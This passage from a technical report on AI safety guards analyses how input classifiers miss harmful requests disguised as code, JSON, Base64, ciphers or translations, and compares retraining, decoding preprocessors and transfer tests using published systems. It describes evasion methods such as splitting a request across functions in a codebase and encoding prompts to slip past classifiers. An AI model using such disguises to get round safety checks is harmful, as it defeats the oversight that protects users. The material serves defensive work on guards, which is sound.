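| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Harmful requests caught | Total alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 1,080 | 7.4% |
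| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 10,079 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 80 | 50,075 | 0.2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard flags 125 harmless requests from developers for every harmful request it stops. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, precision at this rate would rise only from 0.8% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the guard could flag no more than about 1 in 12,500 harmless requests.

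Whether 10,000 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. Spending a minute on every alarm would take human reviewers about 168 hours a day. A second, slower model could check the alarms instead, but it would remove few of the false ones if the same formats also triggered it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a milder response than blocking, in which the older GPT-5.2 may answer a developer's request to GPT-5.3-Codex when automated detection mistakes it for risky cybersecurity work. OpenAI expects this to affect a "very small portion of traffic" but gives no figure.

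The false alarm rate that matters is the average across requests in all the formats developers use. Suppose a guard screens one million requests a day, and 30% of them contain structured data. If it flags 5% of those but only 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 15,700 false alarms a day. A developer who had measured the guard only on prose would have expected 1,000.

Confirming a low false alarm rate takes far more harmless prompts than most tests include. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on 100 harmless prompts of encoded text, but the 95% Wilson interval still reaches 3.7%. With 300 prompts and no false alarms it would reach 1.3%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,800. The operator of a coding assistant can draw these prompts from its own traffic, if its privacy rules allow. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,800 will usually contain none, so people need to check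 only the requests that the guard flags.

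## Adding reformatted examples to the training data

A developer who knows which formats cause a guard to misclassify requests can rewrite part of its training data in those formats and retrain the guard. The developer has to reformat harmless examples too, or the guard may learn to flag the format itself.

### The procedure

Retraining takes seven steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests in plain prose and check their labels. Every reformatted copy inherits the label of its original, so one wrong label in prose can become several in the enlarged set.
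2. Remove near-duplicates, then divide the requests into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the formats. A paired test shows which ones the guard misses, and a sample of ordinary traffic shows which ones harmless users write in. Leave out the formats reserved for testing transfer.
4. Rewrite the same share of harmful and harmless requests in each format, and verify the results as for a test set.
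5. Decide how large that share should be.
6. Train the guard.
7. Set the decision threshold again and repeat the paired test, including the prose version.

Deduplication comes before reformatting because duplicates are easiest to find while every request is still in prose. A text search can match "a recipe for a white loaf" with "a white loaf recipe", but neither shares any words with a Base64 copy. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a way to keep related records together after deduplication. A prompt, its harmless counterpart, and all their reformatted versions and translations form one component, which goes into a single split. The counterpart has to stay with the prompt because the two share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so neither would be new to a guard trained on the other.

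Public benchmark prompts can also end up in training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91% of public benchmark prompts but only 34% of 145 newly written ones, and suggests that the model may have overfit to the benchmarks. The new prompts may instead have been harder. Either way, a developer who tests a retrained guard only on public prompts could badly overestimate its accuracy.

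The best share of reformatted examples probably depends on the guard and its traffic. A developer can train a version of the guard at each of several shares, such as 5%, 15% and 40%, and compare the results on the validation set. Adding the rewritten requests alongside the originals keeps all the original prose but makes training longer.

Hexadecimal encoding doubles the number of characters in a prompt and Base64 adds a third, so encoded examples may exceed a training pipeline's length limit, which for HaloGuard is 1,200 tokens per prompt. If a pipeline cuts off the end of a long prompt, it may remove the harmful part and keep the harmful label. The instructions around the prompt should be the same in training and in use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared seven prompt templates and found that the accuracy of the smallest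 ShieldGemma model varied by 20.7 percentage points.

The new threshold has to be set using harmless data that resembles real traffic, because a training set that is half harmful can't show how often the guard will raise false alarms in use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for Anthropic's input and output guards and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The guards could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the false-alarm rate could be at most 5%. A guard retrained on code also needs a limit on false alarms for harmless prompts in each format.

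### Why harmful and harmless examples need the same formats

Suppose a training set has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests in prose. A developer who is worried about missed attacks rewrites 30% of the harmful requests as code but only 2% of the harmless ones. The set now contains 3,200 code items, of which 3,000 are harmful. A guard that labeled all code unsafe would be right about 94% of them without reading the request. Rewriting 16% of each group produces the same number of code items, but only half are harmful:

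| Training set | Items | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Code | 3,000 | 200 | 94% |
| Unbalanced | Prose | 7,000 | 9,800 | 42% |
| Balanced | Code | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |
| Balanced | Prose | 8,400 | 8,400 | 50% |

In the unbalanced set, plain English becomes weak evidence that a request is safe, so the guard could miss more harmful requests written that way.

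The general rule is simple. Let h be the share of all items that are harmful, a the share of harmful items that the developer rewrites as code, and b the share of harmless items. Then

share of code items that are harmful = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

This equals h whenever a = b. The developer therefore needs to rewrite the same share of each group, even if the groups differ in size. In a set that is 35% harmful, rewriting 16% of each group leaves both the code and the prose 35% harmful.

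The ratio a/b measures how strong the shortcut is. In the unbalanced set it is 15, so a guard that had learned these proportions exactly would multiply the odds of harm by 15 whenever the input was code. For example, a harmless Python function might have content that alone suggests a 5% probability of harm, or odds of 1 to 19. If the guard treats format and content as independent evidence, it raises the odds to 15 to 19, a probability of 44%, which is close to a threshold of 0.5. With equal rates the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 5%.

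Each format has to appear at the same rate among harmful and harmless requests. A developer who wrote 1,600 harmful requests in Base64 and 1,600 harmless ones in Python would have a balanced total, but each format would still predict the label perfectly. Also, if the harmless Python examples only sort lists and parse dates, the guard may learn that Python combined with any security vocabulary means harm. Adding harmless code that analyses malware or stores passwords makes that shortcut unreliable.

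Astroware AI ran into this problem with translated prompts while developing HaloGuard. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, an early version of the training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

Astroware then translated the harmless counterparts too, which reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. The smaller HaloGuard model still flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. Only 29% and 30% of the training records in those two language groups are harmful, a lower share than in English, so an excess of harmful examples cannot explain the high rates. Astroware attributes them to limited coverage of these languages and recommends more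 and cleaner harmless examples near the boundary between harmless and harmful. A developer who adds harmless code examples to balance the harmful ones still has to measure false alarms on harmless code.

### HaloGuard 1.0

In July 2026, Astroware described HaloGuard, a pair of open input guards with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its training data starts from a constitution of 46 policies on what the guards should block and allow, divided into 2,940 subcategories. A language model generates prompts for each subcategory, imitating the length and tone of real prompts so that the guards do not learn to recognise synthetic writing.

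The released corpus has 1,259,451 records:

| Kind of record | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a particular policy | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless everyday requests | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Many of the records in the second row are harmless counterparts of harmful prompts. A harmful prompt about arson, for example, might have a counterpart about how fire investigators detect accelerants. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the pairing exhaustive because every harmful subcategory has a counterpart, though not necessarily every harmful record. Astroware assembled the corpus from a source pool that holds 155,769 of these counterparts.

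A fixed program then changes the form of some prompts. It can put them in JSON, XML, Markdown, tables or code blocks, or encode them in Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or a letter-shifting cipher. It can also change spacing, capitalisation or individual characters. Astroware applies the same wrappers to the harmful and harmless prompts in a pair. It describes the aim as including common disguises in the training data rather than teaching the guard to decode any input.

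A separate process uses language models to add more than 60 attack patterns, such as role-play, claimed authority or an educational pretext. For each subcategory, Astroware builds a grid that combines these patterns with the transformations and with different framings. For the loaf request, the grid might include a direct question and a role-play, each in JSON and in a table. If the training data contained role-play only in prose and JSON only with direct questions, the guard would not have been trained on a role-play in JSON. The grid also lets the developers count the examples in each cell and generate more where there are too few.

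In the source pool, 210,396 records have a fixed transformation and 74,419 have an attack pattern; 25,558 of these have both. Another 623,336 are plain. The released corpus does not record which transformation each item received, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the corpus is reformatted or check that each format appears equally often on harmful and harmless prompts.

The report also lists no transformation that rewrites a request as a program or a logical formula, the two formats in which WildGuard missed about 70% of harmful prompts. A script that works on finished prompts can place a sentence inside a code block, but it cannot easily turn the sentence into a function with arguments. The "code" transformation therefore probably leaves the request as readable prose, much like the empty-wrapper control described earlier.

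Across seven public benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter model has an average miss rate of 9.5% and an average false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Its average F1 is 90.9, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best rival guard in the comparison. The report gives an F1 of about 92 for the larger model, but its error rates conflict, with 7.7% misses and 4.7% false alarms in one place and 9.6% and 3.5% in another.

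These averages do not show whether the format transformations helped. *HaloGuard 1.0* does not compare the guard with one trained in the same way but without the transformations. The benchmarks do not pair prose requests with the same requests written as code, and HaloGuard differs from competing guards in its base model, policies and nearly all of its training data. The largest gains were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Astroware used the training portions of both datasets as examples of style, so familiarity with these sources may explain some of the improvement.

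Astroware argues that most of the remaining misses are labeling errors in the benchmarks. Its reviewers judged that the guard was correct in 77% of the misses they examined, which lowers the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. They reviewed only prompts where the guard disagreed with the benchmark, so, as with GLiGuard, the correction could only improve the score.

Measuring the effect of the transformations would take three training runs. The first guard would train on prose alone, the second on the same prose plus reformatted copies, and the third on the same prose plus as many extra prose requests. The third run is necessary because more data of any kind might help. Comparing the second and third guards on a paired test set would measure what the formats contributed. Astroware trained the smaller model in eight hours on two graphics processors, so all three runs would take about a day.

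### Constitutional Classifiers and its successor

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, introduced the approach that HaloGuard follows. Their task, blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is much narrower than HaloGuard's. Sharma and colleagues had a language model generate prompts and answers from lists of harmful and harmless topics. They then augmented the data by translating and paraphrasing it, varying the system prompt and adding jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. Their description of this stage does not mention source code or data formats, though they withhold some details for security reasons.

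One experiment tested augmentation by training classifiers on a quarter of the training text with different numbers of transformations, then measuring how many harmful prompts each classifier caught within a fixed false-alarm limit. More transformations generally improved detection. However, the experiment pooled all kinds of transformation, so it cannot show how much JSON or Python examples would add on their own.

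A second experiment removed the data generated from the list of harmless topics, but the classifiers still trained on a fixed pool of other harmless text. Sharma and colleagues report that including the harmless topics improved robustness "by over 40%", though they don't state in the text whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch harmful prompts because they allow a lower threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more harmful prompts then pass. In a further test, leaving out any one of three groups of topics (harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry) also made the classifiers worse. The experiments varied topics rather than formats, but the same reasoning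 applies to harmless code.

Harmless examples can also be too similar to harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues left attacks generated by automated red teaming out of their later training data because the supposedly harmless ones resembled the harmful categories too closely, which made the labels unreliable. HaloGuard depends on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples, so its developers reject or rewrite any harmless counterpart that contains practical instructions.

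At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever its content. They also instructed it to flag text that it cannot understand at all. This strict approach makes sense when a single miss could help someone build a weapon and few harmless users invent ciphers. In a coding assistant, where ordinary documentation contains Base64, a similar rule could cause many false alarms.

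The first version of the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the developers prioritized robustness. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It had a longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds, more transformations and a narrower focus on chemical weapons, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change.

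*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which keeps the method of generating training data but changes the architecture, partly because of an attack that uses code. Attackers had spread a harmful request across functions in an otherwise harmless codebase and asked the assistant to reassemble it. This got past the earlier input classifier, even though its training data had been augmented.

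The new design replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in light of it. Once the assistant starts to reassemble the request, the result often resembles the ciphers that the input classifier had already learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore use their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier without any special training.

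Human attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, and 13 in the earlier system in 695,000. The exchange classifier's rate is about half the earlier system's, but both counts of vulnerabilities are small. If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

The final version adds a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier, and the system then combines their scores. This version uses 3.5% as much computation as the earlier system. The refusal rate in a trial on production traffic was 0.05%. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. These comparisons vary the architecture, so they do not isolate the effect of the transformations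 in the training data.

### Full fine-tuning or an adapter

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the guard. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small correction. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted guard uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers to learn for this matrix, compared with about 16.8 million for full fine-tuning.

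Astroware fully fine-tuned both HaloGuard models. Yang and colleagues instead added an adapter with about 4 million parameters to Llama Guard's 8 billion, and this version caught 92% of disguised prompts after training on harmful examples alone. The two projects also differ in their data, base models and tests, so their results do not show whether full fine-tuning or an adapter works better for reformatted requests. A fair comparison would train the same guard on the same balanced data in both ways.

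An adapter is useful when performance on prose matters, because the developer can switch it off to restore the original guard exactly, or apply it only to prompts that contain code or markup, which leaves the labels on plain prose unchanged. An adapter may also be enough when the guard can already read the format, as is probably true of Llama Guard and Python, and only has to learn that harmful requests can appear there. Teaching a small guard to read an unfamiliar encoding probably requires larger changes to its weights.

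Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a model that had only been pretrained than from the same model after training as an assistant. They suggest that the assistant training instilled a notion of harm that conflicted with the policy they wanted the model to learn. Their input classifier also performed better when it generated its verdict as text than when they added a separate classification layer.

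### The cost on plain prose

Adding new surface forms can make a guard worse on the old ones. When Astroware first merged its 46 languages without limits, harmless translations grew to 65.6% of the pool, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks, though *HaloGuard 1.0* does not report how many fewer. Because the merge changed the mix of labels as well as languages, the loss may have come from the extra harmless records as much as from the translations. Astroware then capped the number of translated records for each subcategory and each transformation, and stopped its software from trimming the original English records to make room. The same precautions would suit examples rewritten as code.

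Even training on harmless material may affect a guard. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines this by fine-tuning WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers, chosen without harmful intent. Developers should therefore test a guard on prose again after any retraining, even if the update seems unrelated to safety.

Using one threshold for all formats can also make the guard miss more harmful prose. This happens if harmless Python still gets higher scores than harmless prose after retraining, and the developer raises the threshold until Python meets the false-alarm limit. A separate threshold for each format avoids this, but the software then has to identify the format correctly, and attackers can look for the format with the most lenient threshold. Adding more harmless Python to the training data would address the high scores themselves.

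Whether a loss on prose is acceptable depends on who sends the harmful requests. Suppose retraining lowers the miss rate on Python from 40% to 15% and raises it on prose from 10% to 11%, with no change in false alarms. If 5% of harmful requests arrive as Python and the rest as prose, the overall miss rate barely changes:

before: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%

after: 0.95 × 11% + 0.05 × 15% = 11.2%

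A rise of more than 1.3 points on prose would cancel the gain. But an attacker can try both formats and keep the one that works, and against that attacker the higher of the two miss rates matters most. That rate falls from 40% to 15%.

A one-point rise on prose is also hard to detect. If retraining changes the classifier's labels for 3% of the harmful prose requests, measuring the difference to within one point takes about 1,150 such requests, almost four times the 300 suggested earlier for each format.

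## Decoding or parsing the input before classifying it

A developer can also leave the guard unchanged and add a preprocessor, a program that finds encoded or structured text and recovers readable content from it before the guard runs. The gain could be large. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 prompts written as code, but 98 when it read the plain requests behind them. An actual preprocessor would have to recover those requests from the code, so the gain would be smaller if it failed on some of them.

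### Combining two verdicts

For the JSON version of the loaf request, a parser reads the object and a short program writes out its fields:

> request: recipe; item: plain white loaf; exclude: milk; include: quantities, baking time

The guard can classify this text, the original JSON, or both. If it classifies both, the surrounding software needs a rule for combining the verdicts, usually to block the prompt if either version looks unsafe.

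Suppose a guard misses 40% of harmful requests in their original format and flags 5% of harmless ones, while on the recovered text it misses 15% and flags 3%. If the system blocks a request when the guard flags either version, it misses at most 15% of harmful requests, because a harmful request has to get past the guard twice. It blocks between 5% and 8% of harmless requests, depending on how much the two sets of false alarms overlap. If the system uses only the verdict on the recovered text, it misses 15% of harmful requests and blocks 3% of harmless ones.

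Classifying only the recovered text makes sense when recovery is exact, because nothing is lost. If only part of a prompt is encoded, the program should put the decoded passage back into the prompt so that the guard classifies it together with the surrounding instructions. When a language model recovers the text, the original is worth classifying too, in case the model left something out.

### DecipherGuard

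DecipherGuard, from September 2025, is the modified Llama Guard 3 that caught 98.7% of Base64 prompts in the results above. Its developers built it while deploying a customer-service assistant. It combines the adapter described in the previous section with a decoding program that works in three steps:

1. Try to decode the input as Base64. If this succeeds, keep the result and stop.
2. Otherwise, identify the language with a software library. If it is Zulu, translate the input into English with Google Translate and stop.
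3. Otherwise, try all 26 possible shifts of the Caesar cipher and keep the version that looks most like English. An ordinary English prompt should come out unchanged, since a shift of zero is one of the 26.

Llama Guard then receives only the result, so if a decoder produces the wrong text, the guard classifies that text without the original. Each prompt also goes through at most one successful decoder, so text in a Caesar cipher inside Base64 would still be in the cipher when it reached the guard.

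The developers used the test set described earlier, with ten disguised versions of each harmful request and 22,669 prompts in all. They also ran versions of the guard with one or both parts removed:

| Version | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoders | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With adapter | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

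The last column follows from the combined score, √(catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)). The full system has a combined score of 0.9644 and a catch rate of 0.9405, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9644² / 0.9405 = 1.1%.

The decoders alone added 18.58 percentage points to Llama Guard's average catch rate over the ten disguises, which is close to the maximum possible. They apply to only three of the ten. If they had restored the 81.6% catch rate it had on prose for all three, the average would have risen by about 20.5 points.

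Adding the decoders to the adapter improved the result by only 1.74 points. The published rates for the full system imply that it caught about 87% of the Base64, Zulu and Caesar prompts and 97% of the rest. If the decoders made no difference to the other seven disguises, the adapter alone must have caught about 81% of the encoded prompts. Llama Guard caught 13% of them before training. The adapter was trained on fewer than a hundred examples of each encoding, all of them harmful, so it more likely learned to flag encoded text than to decode it. The test could not show whether this happened because it included no encoded harmless prompts.

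The test attacks also overlap completely with what the developers prepared for. The three decoders match the three encodings in the test, and the adapter's 940 training prompts came from the same ten disguises as the 15,032 test prompts. Some of the requests probably overlap too. If the developers divided each disguise at random and independently, the chance that at least one of a test prompt's nine sister versions was in the training set is

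1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

The 94% catch rate therefore applies to attacks DecipherGuard's developers already knew about, so it is little evidence of how well the guard would handle an encoding for which they supplied neither a decoder nor training examples.

Decoding added 37.7 milliseconds per prompt to the adapted guard's 333. Almost all of the added time comes from the Caesar step, which runs the language detector on every shift. The Zulu figure of 0.5 milliseconds is a median over all the prompts, most of which were not in Zulu, so it mainly reflects language detection. Decoding a Zulu prompt also requires sending the user's text to an outside translation service and waiting for the result.

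### Finding the encoded part of a prompt

DecipherGuard tries to decode the whole input, so it would probably miss a Base64 passage inside an English sentence. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprocessor that searches for such passages, decodes them and adds the marker "DECODED". This takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

Their detection rule, as stated, looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet. The word "loaf" matches, but decoding it gives three bytes that are not valid text. A usable detector would require a longer run of characters and keep the decoded version only if it is readable.

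Ahmed and colleagues report that their guard caught every harmful Base64 prompt at its default threshold. This result would be more informative with a false-alarm rate for harmless Base64 prompts, since a classifier could learn to flag any prompt with the Base64 marker, whether or not the request is harmful.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a more general method that needs no list of encodings. It calculates the average number of characters per token. Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pairs, so common words end up as one token each while unfamiliar strings break into short pieces. In one example, 613 characters of English take 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a Caesar cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 per token.

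They took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways: Base64, a Caesar cipher, binary, leetspeak and reversed text. For each of four tokenizers they chose the threshold that best separated plain prompts from encoded ones. The table shows the accuracy when half the prompts are plain and half encoded:

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on Base64 | Accuracy on reversed text |
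|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 99.1% |

For each tokenizer, the accuracy on the Caesar cipher, leetspeak and binary is the same as on Base64. This suggests that the filter caught almost every prompt in those four encodings and that nearly all the errors were plain English prompts that scored below the threshold. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the errors were 0.4% of all prompts, which would then be 0.8% of the plain ones. A developer could not block that many ordinary prompts, but a mistake does very little harm if a low score only triggers an attempt at decoding.

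Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter misclassifies it as encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan distinguish the two with the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. Their method does not cover encoded text in those scripts.

### Why Base64 stands out and JSON usually does not

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the same word produces different characters depending on where it falls within a group of three. Few long strings recur often enough to earn a token of their own. JSON and Python keep whole words, and a tokenizer trained partly on code also has tokens for common keywords, runs of spaces and pairs of punctuation marks. A shortened loaf request shows the effect:

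```json
{"request": "recipe", "item": "plain white loaf"}
```

This object has 49 characters. If each word and each pair of punctuation marks is one token, with a space joined to whatever follows it, the object has 14 tokens, or 3.5 characters per token. That is above all four thresholds, so the filter would treat the object as ordinary text and would also let through a harmful request written this way.

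Data with short names and numbers could fall below the threshold. The object `{"x": 1, "y": 2}` has 16 characters and might take 12 tokens, or 1.3 characters per token. File hashes, compressed scripts and formulas with single-letter predicates would probably score low too. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test code or JSON as a class, so these are estimates.

They also suggest applying the filter to a sliding window of about five tokens, which would find a short encoded passage inside ordinary prose. This version would probably raise many more alarms on code, because many harmless windows in a program contain little more than brackets, operators and one-letter variables. A coding assistant could find structured text more reliably by trying a JSON or Python parser.

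### What a program can recover exactly

| Format | Method | Recovery | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding | Fixed decoder | Exact | A second encoding underneath |
| Caesar cipher | Try every shift and pick the most plausible text | Exact if it picks the right shift | Very short text, or a language the detector does not expect |
| JSON, YAML, XML | Parser | Exact for names and values | Invalid or incomplete file |
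| Python and other source code | Parser | Exact for the words in the code | Text that the program assembles only when it runs |
| Another natural language | Machine translation | Approximate | Mistranslation |
| Logic or set notation | Restatement by a language model | Approximate | A lost or added condition |

A program can handle nested encodings by decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing. It needs a limit on the number of rounds, and a rule for prompts that still look encoded after the last round or use an encoding that no decoder recognises. Blocking all such prompts would also block developers who paste hashes or binary data, while passing them on would give the guard text it cannot interpret.

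Python's standard parser rejects an entire file for one syntax error, which is a problem because people often paste unfinished code into a coding assistant. It also discards comments, which may well contain the request, so the preprocessor has to collect them separately. ToolRosetta's parser also has limited coverage, since its perfect round trips include only the agent actions it could convert. When parsing fails, the preprocessor can still extract the readable names, strings and comments, but it should mark the result as partial and send the original to the guard as well.

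### Restating the request with a language model

For logic, mathematics and complicated programs, a developer can ask a language model what the prompt requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They instructed each model to restate a prompt as a plain request in one or two sentences without answering it, and a guard then read the restatement. The test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in eleven disguises. Five of the disguises were text, including Base64, formal logic and a code-completion template, and six were images.

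The code template gave the worst result. The five guards in the test blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain text and 43.4% inside the template. After restatement they blocked only 18% to 27%. Llama Guard 3's block rate on code prompts fell from 94% to 21% when it protected one model and from 92% to 12% when it protected the other. A restatement can lose the harmful part by describing the program instead of its purpose. For the loaf request, "Complete a Python function that fills a list" would describe the code accurately without mentioning bread.

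Llama Guard's 94% also overstates its performance. The guard flagged 61% of harmless requests in the same template, compared with 10% in plain text, so it was partly reacting to the code. By contrast, it had missed 80% of prompts in the Code Chameleon wrapper.

The models did worst on the formats from which a program can recover the original request exactly. Their restatements matched the original for 0% of Base64 prompts and 3% to 4% of code prompts. An ordinary decoder exactly recovered all 120 of the Base64 prompts that Zhang and colleagues checked. The code template contains the request word for word, so a parser might have extracted it too. A larger model would probably restate more of these prompts correctly, but for Base64 a decoder would still be faster and more reliable.

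Checking the original as well as the restatement recovers some of the losses. The next table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded in at least one of the eleven disguises, and how many harmless prompts the whole system refused, with the 7-billion-parameter model as the assistant:

| What the guard read | WildGuard: harmful requests that succeeded | WildGuard: harmless refused | Llama Guard 3: harmful requests that succeeded | Llama Guard 3: harmless refused |
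|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| Restatement only | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| Both | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

With no guard, 89% of the harmful requests succeeded and the assistant refused 25.8% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts come from a set chosen to look harmful, so refusal rates on ordinary traffic would be much lower. The image disguises also account for part of the change, because a text-only guard cannot process an image until the model transcribes it, and the "both" condition includes that transcription. On harmless text alone, replacing the original with a restatement lowered the refusal rate with WildGuard from 79% to 68%.

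The effect of the restatement depends on how the developer words the instruction. One alternative wording cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 45% to 28% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 63.5% to 78.5%. The extra step also roughly doubled the running time.

BELLS offers some indirect support for screening prompts with a general model before they reach the assistant. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to judge prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had labeled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The researchers conclude that misuse detection could be made much more robust with simple scaffolding, meaning software that asks the model for a verdict first and withholds the answer if the verdict is "harmful".

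They did not test such a scaffold, and their judges read each prompt as sent. The result shows that a general model can often produce a useful verdict but does not act on it. It does not show whether the verdict improves when the model first writes out the request in plain words, and the losses on code in *Blind, Not Weak* show that the verdict can get worse.

### Preprocessing compared with retraining

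Preprocessing works with hosted guards that a customer cannot retrain, and one decoder can serve several guards. Error rates on prose stay the same as long as the decoder leaves ordinary prompts unchanged. Preprocessing also lets the guard judge harmless encoded text by its content, since a bread recipe in Base64 reaches the guard as a bread recipe. A guard retrained on encoded text needs a balance of harmful and harmless examples to learn to tell them apart.

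Retraining happens once and adds little or nothing to the time per prompt. DecipherGuard's adapter took 58 minutes to train on two consumer graphics cards, whereas its decoders run on every prompt. Retraining can also help with disguises that have nothing to decode, such as role-play.

For source code, the DecipherGuard results favor retraining. Its decoders don't help with the two code disguises in the test, yet the full system must have caught at least 90% of those prompts on average. Otherwise its overall rate would have been lower, even with a perfect score on the five role-play and similar templates. As with the encodings, part of that 90% may come from flagging the disguise itself. A parser that extracts names, strings and comments could be tested on the same prompts without training, and running both approaches on the harmless half of a paired test set would show which raises fewer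 false alarms.

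## Testing whether gains carry over to new formats and programming languages

A developer chooses training formats in advance, but an attacker can pick a different one. Retraining a guard on Python may also help it with JavaScript, or only with the template in the training data. DecipherGuard's 94% catch rate does not show whether gains carry over to new formats, because its training prompts covered every disguise in the test. A transfer test needs formats that the developer kept out of training.

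### Levels of transfer

A new format can be very close to the training data or far from it. Suppose a developer trains a guard on requests written as Python calls:

```python
recipe(item="plain white loaf", exclude=["milk"])
```

The same request looks almost identical in JavaScript:

```javascript
recipe({item: "plain white loaf", exclude: ["milk"]});
```

In SQL, the language for querying databases, it has a different structure:

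```sql
SELECT recipe FROM recipes
WHERE item = 'plain white loaf' AND contains_milk = FALSE;
```

The table lists the main kinds of change, roughly in order of distance from the training data:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | A Python call asking for a rye loaf |
| The template | A Python class with comments that ask for the white loaf |
| The programming language | The JavaScript or SQL version |
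| The format family | A logical formula |
| The combination | A JSON object inside a Python string, when training contained JSON and Python only separately |

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, draw similar distinctions for guards that read prompts, conversations and logs of AI agents. They call an input "schema-unseen" if its general type is familiar to the guard but its layout is new, "family-unseen" if the type itself is new, and "composition-unseen" if it combines familiar features for the first time. New subject matter is a separate category, "content-unseen". A test that changes both the topic and the format cannot show which of them caused a miss.

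A random split measures, at best, transfer to new requests. If a developer shuffles all the examples and sets aside a fifth for testing, the test set contains the same templates and languages as the training set. It may also contain few or no new requests. If each request has five versions, the chance that a test item's other four versions are all in the test set too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split fixes this leak, but every format in the test set still appears in training.

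### Leaving out one format at a time

In a leave-one-format-out test, the developer trains the guard on every format except one, tests it on the missing format, and repeats this for each format. The developer also needs two other guards for comparison, one trained without any reformatted data and one trained on all the formats. All the guards train on the same requests and are tested on a separate set of requests.

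The miss rates below are invented. They assume 300 harmful requests per format and thresholds at which each guard flags 2% of harmless requests in the same format.

| Tested format | Missed before retraining | Missed after training on all five | Missed after training on the other four | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 40% | 10% | 13% | 90% |
| JavaScript | 38% | 10% | 12% | 93% |
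| SQL | 35% | 11% | 20% | 63% |
| JSON | 20% | 6% | 9% | 79% |
| Logic | 60% | 20% | 52% | 20% |

The last column is

share of gain that survives = (before − held out) / (before − trained on all).

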